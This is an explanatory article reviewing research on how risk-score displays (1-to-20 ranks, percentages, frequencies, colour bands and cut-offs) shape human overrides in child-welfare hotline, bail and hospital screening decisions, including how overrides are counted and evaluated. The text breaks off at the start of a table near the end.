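# How Risk-Score Displays Shape Human Overrides in Screening Decisions

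## How risk scores enter screening decisions and how overrides are counted

A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks or estimates the chance of a bad outcome, such as a judge ordering a child's removal from home, a defendant missing a court date, or a patient developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Child-welfare agencies, courts and hospitals in the United States use these scores for screening, which means quickly sorting many cases into those that get further attention and those that do not. A person usually still makes the decision and can follow the tool or override it. How often people override it, and whether they do so in the right cases, depends partly on how good the score is and partly on the display, which is everything they see of the tool's output: the number, any band or colour, the wording, the default, the explanation and the timing.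 People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now do similar work when they approve or refuse what an agent proposes.

### From a report to a decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score at its child-maltreatment hotline since August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services describes the score in its public document *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement.

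Suppose a teacher phones the hotline about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. A call screener records the allegation and the names of the people in the household. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of reports of physical or sexual abuse, but neglect, truancy and parental drug use fall under a different statute, which lets staff investigate or close the report. The teacher's call is one of these discretionary reports, which made up about 82% of the total once the tool was in place, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

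The screener checks the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. For some high and low scores, the screen shows a label and a preset decision instead of the number. The screener then recommends screening the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it without one. A supervisor, who has the recommendation, score and case notes, makes the final decision or sends the report back for more information. If the supervisor screens the report in, a caseworker visits the family. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot influence what they conclude in the home (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

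Even for this one office, published accounts differ on whether screeners run the tool before or after making their recommendation. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who use the score in forming their recommendation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who recommend first and run the tool afterwards.

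Other hotlines divide the work differently. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning. One member reads the allegation aloud, another looks up the score, and the team talks until everyone agrees. The screen shows numbers but no recommended action. MIT News described a Colorado agency where teams took about ten minutes per case. One visiting researcher said it is hard to be handed a number between 1 and 20 and told to work it into the job.

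In a bail court, a judge makes the decision, and the tool provides a recommendation as well as scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there receive a report that scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The report also includes a recommendation to release or detain, a description of the charges and any concerns from a pretrial services officer. The judge generally decides from this report before the hearing. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attends. The judge can release the defendant outright, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail or order detention. Courts elsewhere work at a similar pace. In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele,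 Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who use another bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and noted that a judge may make dozens of release decisions in one session.

On a hospital ward, software typically recomputes a patient's risk score automatically from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record. When the score passes a preset level, an alert goes to a nurse or doctor, who may be busy with someone else. The clinician examines the patient and then orders tests, starts treatment or dismisses the alert, which may well be false. The patient's condition over the following hours gives some indication of whether the score or the clinician was right, although treatment also affects that condition.

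### What counts as an override

An override is a final human decision that differs from the tool's recommendation or from its default, the decision that stands unless someone changes it. Overrides of the bail report are fairly easy to count because it gives a recommendation of either "release" or "detain". Angelova and colleagues report that judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, with rates of 12% for recommendations to release and 54% for recommendations to detain.

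Even here, the number of overrides depends on how cases are classified. The researchers class a defendant who cannot pay money bail as detained. When the tool advises release and the judge sets bail, whether the case counts as an override can therefore depend on whether the defendant can pay. The pretrial officer also recommends departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. A judge who follows that recommendation is also overriding the algorithm.

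The difficulty with a bare number is more basic, because whether a decision counts as an override depends on a cut-off, the score at which the band, recommendation or default changes, and a bare number has none. Suppose the teacher's call gets a 13 and the supervisor screens it in. Cheng and colleagues faced this problem when they compared Allegheny's workers with a hypothetical policy of obeying the tool. They treated 15 and above as advice to investigate and anything lower as advice to close, because the display's "high" band started at 15 and because this cut-off would have sent roughly as many reports to investigation as the workers did. By that rule, the supervisor's decision is an override. But they also suggest that workers read the middle band, 10 to 14, as carrying no recommendation, in which case the decision is not an override.

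An explicit flag does not settle everything either. In its early years, the Allegheny tool labelled its highest-scoring reports "mandatory" screen-ins, which supervisors could nevertheless set aside. Three sources allow a calculation of how often they did so:

- Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a concurrence rate of 61% for flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018, which implies 39% overrides.
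- De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screened in 66% of the cases that carried the label on screen between August 2016 and December 2017, which implies 34%.
- Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors screened out 21.0% of flagged children, in data that run to May 2018.

The periods overlap heavily, so a change in behaviour is unlikely to explain the whole spread. The unit of counting differs. A referral can list several children, so counting by child gives large families more weight than counting by referral. The scores also differ, because a software fault put wrong scores on some screens during the tool's first year and a half. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the label that staff saw, whereas Cheng and colleagues used scores recalculated afterwards. When De-Arteaga and colleagues used recalculated scores, the share screened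 in was 71%, so the choice of score alone moved the implied override rate from 34% to 29%. A comparison of override rates between two agencies would need to use the same unit of counting and the same type of score.

### Why an override rate says little about quality

People can rely on a tool too much or too little. Automation bias means following a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. For example, a doctor commits an error of commission by ordering an invasive test because of an alert that the patient's chart already contradicts, and a screener commits an error of omission by closing a worrying report because its score is low. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of discounting a tool's advice even when it is more accurate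 than one's own judgement. It often starts after people see the tool make a mistake.

Whether people over-rely on an algorithm or distrust it seems to depend partly on the kind of task. Much of the research on automation bias comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and control rooms, where a correct answer exists and the operator could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts of what people will do, where any forecaster will be wrong fairly often. Hotline and bail decisions rely on forecasts of that kind, while recognising sepsis is closer to diagnosis.

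A low override rate is consistent with either automation bias or careful staff using a good tool. A high rate could come from aversion to the tool or from a tool that needs a lot of correcting. Counting corrective overrides, which are overrides in cases where the tool was wrong, separates these possibilities. For example, if a tool flags 100 cases, 20 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each override 10 of the flags, their override rates are the same even if one made more corrective overrides than the other.

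| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Corrective overrides | 8 | 2 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the tool's 20 errors caught | 40% | 10% |
| Correct flags wrongly dismissed | 2 | 8 |
| Errors left after review | 14 | 26 |

The two reviewers would look identical in an audit that measured only the override rate. But A reduces the errors among these cases from 20 to 14, while B raises them to 26 by fixing two mistakes and adding eight. An office that employed only B would make fewer errors if it always followed the tool. B picks which flags to override no better than chance, since ten flags picked at random would include two wrong ones on average.

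If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. But the harms are rarely equal. Suppose dismissing a justified flag does four times as much harm as acting on a wrong one. Reviewer A's eight corrections then prevent 8 units of harm, and the two bad dismissals cause 8, so there is no net gain even though 80% of the overrides were right. The table also covers only flagged cases, so it leaves out any errors of omission among the cases the tool did not flag.

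Angelova and colleagues sorted bail judges by whether their decisions led to more or less misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) than following the risk tool would have at the same release rate. Judges who did better than the tool and judges who did worse overrode it at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Nearly 70% of all the judges made override decisions no better than random.

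The example makes it look too easy to tell when a tool is wrong. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 20, the highest possible, corresponds to a 48% predicted chance of removal within two years. If that prediction is accurate, slightly more than half of the children with that score will stay at home over those two years. If a team screens out one of these children and no removal follows, that alone does not show that the team caught an error.

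Some scores are more plainly wrong. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they overrode one high score because it seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and they saw no other immediate danger. In another case, workers screened in a report with a low score because the caller had described troubling details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no data on the visit.

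Some departures from a score don't mean that the score or the staff were wrong, because the screening decision depends on legal criteria that the score doesn't measure. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency. Conversely, a child with a long history may get a high score when the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, and staff should then screen the report out.

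### Outcomes that nobody observes

When the tool advises release and the judge orders detention, evaluating the override requires knowing whether the defendant, if released, would have returned to court and avoided a new arrest. This cannot be observed, because a person in jail cannot show whether they would have done so. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases have an outcome, or label. DeMichele and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a judge detains everyone and nobody can count the needless detentions.

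The result can depend heavily on what is assumed about the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota. About 60 judges take turns, so which judge hears a case is close to chance, and some judges release far more people than others. When a judge releases nearly all defendants at or below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those released shows how risky the whole group is. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct that would follow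 if the tool released everyone up to that score.

They then compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

ΔM = (misconduct rate among the people the judge releases) − (estimated misconduct rate among the people the tool would release)

A positive ΔM means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. Holding the release rate equal matters because a judge may override the tool simply from being stricter than its designers. A stricter judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the tool gets a ΔM of zero. The method assumes that the extended line is roughly right and that judges care about the misconduct the law tells them to consider, although the researchers found similar results under several alternative assumptions.

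In child welfare, outcomes can be observed, but the screening decision affects them. Cheng and colleagues assume that a child whose report staff screen out is less likely to end up in foster care, and more likely to be the subject of another report, than the same child would be after an investigation. Later events are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened under the opposite decision, and comparisons based on them are fragile. The team first found the tool alone 4.5% more accurate than workers using it. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), they redid the calculations, found the tool alone 2% less accurate, and concluded that their analyses could not settle which was better. Hospitals have a similar problem, because when a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and never becomes seriously ill, either the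 alert was false or the treatment worked.

### What different studies can show

**Trials that give or withhold a score** measure the effect of giving staff access to the tool. Grimon and Mills ran a 17-month trial with 4,681 children in which Colorado teams could look up scores for randomly chosen households, while the same software showed no score for the rest. The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, so the researchers could see them whether or not a child's family was investigated. Access to the score cut injury-related hospital admissions by 21%, while the overall rate of investigation stayed about the same.

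Allegheny's before-and-after figures show why random assignment is useful. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigated children for whom the agency opened a case fell by 20% among discretionary reports. That share also fell by 18.4% among reports that the law requires the agency to investigate, where the tool played no part. Without the second figure, readers might have credited the tool with a change that was happening anyway. The Colorado trial cannot show which part of the display was responsible for the effect, since every team with access saw the same screen.

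**Comparisons at a cut-off** estimate the effect of something that changes at a particular score. The usual method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it. It assumes that people a point apart on a fine scale are nearly the same, so a sudden jump in decisions must come from whatever changes at the cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 88% of the defendants whom the tool marked for release and 54% of those it marked for detention. Most of that 34-point gap could reflect the second group's longer criminal records. But Angelova and colleagues found that the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points exactly where the recommendation switches, which a gradual rise in risk would not explain.

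The method requires cases on either side of the cut-off to be comparable, which they are not if staff can adjust scores to move them across it. It also gives little information about cases far from the cut-off, and it measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the cut-off. In this city, the new-arrest score on the report goes from 5 to 6 at the same point where the advice changes from release to detain, so the 14-point difference reflects the number and the advice together.

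**Experiments that vary the format** can separate such effects. Researchers show people the same case with the same score and change one feature of the display, such as by replacing a number with a percentage or adding a colour. They can check each answer by using old cases with known outcomes, although for bail this limits them to defendants whom a judge released. The main weakness is a lack of realism, since many of these experiments recruit online workers to make simulated decisions. Kawakami and colleagues caution that such studies may teach little about social work or criminal justice. Participants have no live caller or supervisor, and no child is harmed if they are wrong.

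Field trials of display format would combine the strengths of these designs by showing working staff the same score in different forms and tracking their real decisions. Such trials are the rarest kind of evidence because an agency normally installs one screen for everybody, often while introducing new rules. The evaluation that Allegheny commissioned therefore attributes its results to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

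## Showing risk as a score, a percentage or a frequency

Software converts probabilities into the scores from 1 to 20 that hotline staff see in Allegheny County and parts of Colorado. The conversion changes how serious a case looks, so it may also change when staff override the score. Other tools show the probability itself, as a percentage ("14%") or a frequency ("14 in 100 children"), and researchers have tested both formats on clinicians, judges and jurors.

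### How a probability becomes a score

The model in the large Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied draws on several hundred facts about a household, above all its members' past contact with child protection. From these it estimates a child's chance of removal from home within two years. To turn such estimates into scores, developers rank a large set of reference cases from lowest to highest risk and cut the ranking into twenty groups of equal size, called ventiles, which hold 5% of the cases each. A new child gets the number of the group that matches the estimate. If F is the share of reference cases in which the estimate is lower, then:

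score = (20 × F, rounded down) + 1

For a child whose estimate is higher than those of 72% of the reference cases, 20 × 0.72 is 14.4, which rounds down to 14, and adding 1 gives a score of 15.

Grimon and Mills report the chance of removal at three scores. The other columns below follow from the arithmetic.

| Score | Reference cases in lower groups | Chance of removal within two years | Children in 100 who stay at home |
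|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | under 0.5% | more than 99 |
| 15 | 70% | 14% | about 86 |
| 20 | 95% | 48% | about 52 |

A score of 15 out of 20 is fairly high as a rank, since 70% of cases fall in lower groups. Yet about 86 in 100 children with that score stay at home. Anyone who read the score as a 75% risk would overstate the risk more than fivefold.

The score also hides how unevenly risk rises. The chance of removal goes up by about one percentage point per step on average between 1 and 15, but by almost seven points per step between 15 and 20. Moving from 6 to 8 therefore reflects a much smaller increase in risk than moving from 18 to 20, although the two gaps look the same on the screen. The score also hides differences within each group, since a child who only just reaches the top 5% gets the same 20 as the child with the highest estimate in the county.

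A score means little unless the reader knows which cases the developers ranked and how often removal happens among them. In Douglas County, another Colorado county with its own version of the tool, a score of 20 corresponded to a 35% chance of removal, while the same score corresponded to a 48% chance in the larger county.

When a report names several children, as the average report in the larger county does, the screen lists a score for each child but gives most prominence to the highest. The highest of three scores will tend to be above the typical one, though the distortion may be small because siblings usually have similar scores.

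A rank would still be enough if the agency only had to choose which families its investigators should visit first. The larger county investigates about 30% of reports, and scores of 15 to 20 cover the top 30% of the ranking. But a rank is a poor guide to how worried a team should be about a particular child.

### What workers in Douglas County did with the number

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of meetings where teams discussed referrals. Researchers can usually see only the decisions that staff record, or ask staff afterwards how they used a tool. Douglas County filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced its tool, and 41 recordings survived. They cover 207 referrals, with discussions averaging about 12 minutes each.

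The screen showed both a score and a probability. A dial on the left gave the score, and a chart in the middle gave the removal rate at every score. Teams with access opened this screen after a first round of discussion and were supposed to consider it in their final decision. Everyone had attended a three-hour training session, but some workers admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant.

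In the transcripts, workers discussed only the score and never the removal rates. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and were frustrated by the ones in between. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Another called middle scores "useless". A team that was undecided about a complicated referral looked up the score, found an 8, and thought it matched their indecision.

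That last reaction suggests that the scale misled workers. In Douglas County, a score below 9 meant a chance of removal under 5%, so at least 95 in 100 children with an 8 would stay at home. That is far from a toss-up, but an 8 is close to the middle of a dial that runs to 20, and workers may have been reading the middle of the ranking as an even chance.

Ignoring middle scores is somewhat reasonable, though. Eiermann and colleagues point out that removal rates differed only moderately across the middle of the scale, so the difference between a 9 and an 11, for example, may not deserve much attention. But a middle score still carries some information, because it places the child well below the highest-risk group.

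Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that matched what the team already thought. Workers accepted it and moved on. When a score differed from the team's view, they discussed it much more, but mostly talked about what was wrong with it. One worker was surprised by a score but said that it "doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily".

Workers explained such disagreements by saying that the tool put too much weight on the past, was too sensitive to particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the current allegation, so it could not account for a new injury or a recent family crisis. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. But workers also wrongly attributed some scores to a parent's criminal record, which was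 in their own files but not in the model. They looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, so even their sound objections do not show that they were overriding the right cases.

Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both towards more intervention. In one, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse for lack of information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker argued that the child's cuts were still unexplained and urged the others to reconsider. In the other, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that plan, and the team contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation.

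Eiermann and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a screen-in changed with each additional point on the score. Each point was associated with about 2% lower odds (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.06. At the upper end, a score ten points higher would raise the probability of a screen-in from 50% to about 64%, so the data cannot rule out a moderate link. The regression also cannot isolate the effect of seeing a score. Teams that never saw one would still screen in high-scoring children more often if family history influenced both their decisions and the model's scores. The lack of a clear link suggests that decisions depended mainly on other things, probably including the allegation itself. In the larger trial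 that produced the recordings, however, teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases.

The transcripts come from one county's early use of a tool it has since updated. Workers knew that researchers were filming them and said so on camera, although their small talk about their private lives suggests they weren't censoring themselves much. Scores were available for only some of the 207 referrals, because the county gave access to randomly chosen teams and reports that arrived after 5 pm had no score when the team met. The two changed decisions are therefore a larger share of the cases with available scores than 2 in 207, but they are still few.

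### Percentages, frequencies and words in experiments

Most experiments on the wording of risk come from forensic psychology, in which clinicians assess how dangerous a patient or defendant is, often for a court. The decisions in these experiments are simulated. None of the experiments described here tested a score from 1 to 20, but they tested alternatives an agency might use instead.

Stating a probability seems to help people match their decisions to the risk. Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, gave 60 experienced forensic clinicians two case histories, one for a patient with a relatively high risk of violent reoffending and one for a low-risk patient. The clinicians distinguished most clearly between the two patients' security placements when the file included a summary statement of the probability. Without it,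 they tended to be cautious, and some declined to decide. The study compared files with and without the statement, so it does not show whether percentages work better than ranks or frequencies. It did measure whether decisions followed risk, whereas many experiments on wording measure only whether people become stricter.

Percentages and frequencies are mathematically the same, but clinicians have reacted to them differently. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 replies (28%). The respondents, who were forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, read summaries about hospital patients with mental disorders and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They judged patients to be much more dangerous when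 the researchers gave the risk as a frequency than when they gave a comparable probability. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) report that clinicians who read "20 out of 100 patients" were also more likely to keep the patient in hospital than those who read "20% likely".

Slovic and colleagues suggest that frequencies call up more frightening images than percentages do. Someone who reads "20 out of 100" may picture twenty people committing violence, while "20%" is abstract. Monahan and colleagues tested this explanation on 226 experienced clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. If imagery was responsible, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect as a frequency. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

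Slovic and colleagues also found that the layout of a scale affects people's estimates. Clinicians judged patients less likely to cause harm when the answer options distinguished more finely among small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. Hotline staff read a scale instead of answering on one, so the finding doesn't apply to them directly. But it is more plausible, given this result, that Douglas County's workers read the middle of the dial as medium risk.

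Court staff seem less sensitive to the wording. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (2023), Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues tested 246 people who work on pretrial decisions, including judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial officers. Each read about a man charged with stealing from a pawn shop. Two of the researchers described the different wordings in Policy Research's podcast *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don’t Add Up* (2023). Some participants read that he had, for example, a 10% chance of being rearrested, and others that 1 in 10 people like him are rearrested. Some saw the chance of failure, and others the chance that he would return to court and stay out of trouble. Neither change affected their recommendations.

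Participants were more likely to attach conditions to the man's release if his risk was high, but only when the researchers described him as white. Most participants chose conditions for a man described as Black, whether his risk was high or low. Better wording can hardly improve a decision if the person making it does not act on the number. On the podcast, the researchers said that one study was not enough to settle whether presentation matters.

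The imagery explanation could account for part of the difference between the court staff and the clinicians, since a theft from a pawn shop is less frightening to picture than an attack by a patient. It fits less well with a University of Alabama study, *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, in which 403 judges considered whether to commit a person to hospital because of a risk of violence. The judges ruled no more strictly after reading a frequency than after a percentage or a category. Perhaps judges rely more on legal standards than clinicians do. Only 18% of the judges the researcher approached took part, so they may not be typical.

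Many people prefer words to numbers for describing risk, though this preference does not show that they decide better with words. The Alabama judges rated categories the most useful of the three ways of stating a prediction. *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008) noted that forensic clinicians also tend to prefer terms such as "high risk". Some of the family doctors interviewed for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* preferred simple categories when talking to patients because they made the conversations less confusing.

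Two experiments with laypeople compared words and numbers directly, and at first sight their results conflict. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues asked 211 people who had reported for jury duty to read about a sexual offender with either a low or a high score on the Static-99R, a tool that estimates the risk of another sexual offence. According to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, participants rated the high scorer as riskier than the low scorer when the report used a category such as "high risk", but rated them almost identically when it gave the percentage of comparable offenders who reoffend.

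Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues played a recording of expert testimony about a defendant to 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Those who heard only that he was a "medium risk" severely overestimated his chance of violence, while those who heard a numerical estimate came closer to the expert's figure. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* adds that a bar chart and a medical example, meant to explain how common violence is, made no further difference. The participants' sentencing and release decisions did not differ between the formats.

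Varela and colleagues tested whether people could tell a high risk from a low one, while Batastini and colleagues tested whether people's estimates for a single defendant were about right. A label makes it easy to see that one person is riskier than another, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is. A percentage gives the likelihood, but a juror who has never seen another one can't tell whether 14% is high or low. Neither experiment tested people who make such decisions for a living. Hotline staff look at scores every working day and could learn what is typical, so they might do better with percentages than jurors do.

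### Whether staff would use a percentage better than a rank

A score of 15 sounds much worse than a 14% chance, but showing staff the percentage as well may not help them judge cases better. Adding it to a display that already has a rank is evidently not enough to get people to talk about it. Both Colorado counties had the percentage on the screen. In the larger one, it appeared in the bottom-left corner. Grimon and Mills report that workers there knew that the chance of removal did not rise evenly with the score, yet they seem to have discussed only the score. In Douglas County, the removal rates were on a chart in the middle of the screen, and nobody mentioned them either.

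Staff might still use a percentage if it were the main number. The score was more prominent in both counties, and in the larger one, team members read it aloud and usually wrote it in their notes. Some workers may also have looked at the percentage without mentioning it. Neither county showed some teams only the score and others only the percentage, so the trials don't show which number works better.

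A better graph might help some people distinguish between risk levels. Hilton, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication*, showed four kinds of graph to 442 undergraduates, who recommended security levels for two offenders one risk category apart. Among students who were less comfortable with numbers, a bar graph of probabilities produced the clearest distinction between the two offenders. But the students had only two cases to compare, and the graph was central to their task, so the result may not apply to a hotline team that has about 12 minutes to discuss a family history, a caller's account and a legal test.

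If an agency replaced the rank with a percentage, most cases would look less alarming. Staff might close more reports that do not need an investigation, but they might also close some that do, because a serious allegation can justify a visit even when removal is very unlikely. Showing "14 in 100 children" instead of a percentage could make staff more cautious, if they react as the forensic clinicians did. The tool has been useful even with a rank, since the fall in injury admissions in Grimon and Mills's trial happened while teams were discussing scores from 1 to 20.

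Percentages would solve only part of the problem with middle scores. A team that saw "under 5%" instead of an 8 would be less likely to mistake the risk for an even chance, but it would still have to decide whether 5% was high enough to matter. Eiermann and colleagues note that the teams could have agreed on a removal rate above which they would lean towards investigating, so that every middle score counted either for or against an investigation. They found no sign in the transcripts that any team did this.

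## Risk bands, colours and cut-offs

Many tools sort scores into risk bands, which are ranges labelled with a word such as "high" or a colour such as orange. Bands could help with the middle scores that Douglas County's workers struggled to use, because a word or colour seems easier to interpret than an 8 or a 12. But two cases with almost the same risk get different labels if they fall on either side of a cut-off between bands, so staff may treat them differently.

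### Why a small difference can look large

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a child-welfare hotline where the screen changes from orange ("high") to red ("very high") when the model's output reaches 0.73. A child with an output of 0.72 would get the same word and colour as a child at 0.56, but a different word and colour from a child at 0.74, even though 0.72 is much closer to 0.74.

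The county deliberately attached no recommended action to any band, but Haim and Vaithianathan think workers could plausibly read "high" or "very high" as a recommendation to screen the report in. Workers may also think about how a decision would look later. If a child came to harm, a supervisor would probably find it harder to defend closing a report marked red than one marked orange.

A child just above a cut-off is hardly at greater risk than a child just below it, so when a label changes decisions there, the extra investigations don't go to children who need them more. Bands can still help further from the cut-offs, where they separate cases that really differ, as the category labels did in the jury experiment by Varela and colleagues.

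### Five colours at one hotline

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large, semi-urban county in the western United States that introduced its tool in December 2021. Their data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, each pairing one child with one report. The screen shows a score from 1 to 20, one of five bands from "very low" to "very high", and a colour from green to red. The model uses past records, but not the current allegation, to predict removal from home within two years.

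A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss as many as four reports in an hour. They can close a report or screen it in, either by sending it for an informal family assessment or by opening a formal investigation. A formal investigation must end in a finding on the allegation, and a finding against an adult usually puts that person on a state register, which can bar them from some jobs. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, teams that met in the morning could see the score but afternoon teams could not.

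The researchers used regression discontinuity to measure the effect of the bands. They had the model's raw output for every report, so they could compare decisions on reports within 0.10 on either side of each cut-off.

| Cut-off in the model's output | Change of band | Screen-ins | Formal investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | very low to low | fell | no detectable change |
| 0.40 | low to medium | no detectable change | no detectable change |
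| 0.55 | medium (yellow) to high (orange) | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| 0.73 | high (orange) to very high (red) | rose | rose |

Most changes of band made no detectable difference. The increase at the top fits the attention that Douglas County's workers paid to very high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) also found reactions concentrated at the top, in a randomised evaluation with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. But the evaluation tested access to a score, so it does not show that a red label has an effect of its own.

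The fall in screen-ins from "very low" to "low" is hard to explain, because if workers treat bands as advice, moving up a band should make an investigation more likely or make no difference. The fall may be due to chance. The researchers checked two outcomes at four cut-offs, and eight independent checks at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time if the bands had no effect.

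The same doubt applies to the change from orange to red. Screen-ins and formal investigations both rose there, but every formal investigation is also a screen-in, so the two increases are not independent evidence.

### How much the colour result can support

Haim and Vaithianathan show the comparisons at the cut-offs only in plots, without a table of estimates or margins of error. They call the effects modest, but a reader cannot tell whether the red band raised screen-ins by two percentage points or ten. The results are in a working paper, and Vaithianathan has worked on tools of this kind, including the one in Douglas County.

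Even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of the colour. When the score goes from 14 to 15, for example, the word changes from "medium" to "high" and the colour changes from yellow to orange. The researchers do not report whether decisions also change when the score rises by a point within a band, say from 15 to 16. If decisions jumped only at the edges of bands, the word or colour would be the likely cause.

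They also don't say whether the plots include only reports whose score the team could see. The data contain scores for every report, including those from afternoon sessions and from before the tool existed. Including reports whose scores the team couldn't see would make a real effect look smaller. Plotting morning and afternoon reports separately would help test whether the display causes the jump, which should then appear only in the morning.

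Staff who fill in a risk assessment themselves can sometimes change the answers to get a different result, which is a common problem for cut-off comparisons. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research in which some child-welfare workers manipulated their tool in a state that applied it strictly. This is less of a worry in the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, because software calculates the score from existing records and teams have little opportunity to move a case across a cut-off.

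The cut-offs are easy to misread because the model's outputs cannot be literal chances of removal, although Haim and Vaithianathan call them probabilities. If they were literal chances, the number of children in each band would imply that at least a third of the children reported after the tool's introduction would later be removed from home. About 2% were recorded as removed within two years. The follow-up period was too short for many of the reports, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The outputs can still rank cases, which is enough for a comparison at a cut-off, but an agency that displayed 0.73 as "73%" would greatly exaggerate the danger.

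### The effect of having the screen at all

The comparison between morning and afternoon sessions was meant to test whether access to the whole screen changes decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access reduced screen-ins for low-risk reports, did not increase them for higher-risk reports, and had less effect over time.

This conclusion is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because morning and afternoon teams could differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what we would expect if the tool reduced screen-ins. The mix of cases also differed. For example, schools and the police accounted for different shares of the reports in the two sessions.

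The usual solution is a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much the gap between two groups changes after one of them gets the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan set out such a model, but unreliable timestamps left them without session labels for the period before the tool, and they acknowledge that they could not carry out a simple version. They therefore cannot show how far apart the two groups were beforehand. This problem affects the estimates of access much more than the comparisons at the cut-offs, which do not depend on morning and afternoon teams being alike.

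The paper also contradicts itself about low-risk reports. In the abstract, the researchers write that access reduced screen-ins for these reports. In the results, they attribute the overall effect mainly to *increased* screen-ins for low-risk and very-low-risk reports, then describe a further analysis in which the effect on low-risk reports is negative. Their regressions support a decrease. Adding up the coefficients in the models with the most controls gives these changes in the screen-in rate, in percentage points:

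| Band | When the team used the tool | When the tool was available |
|---|---|---|
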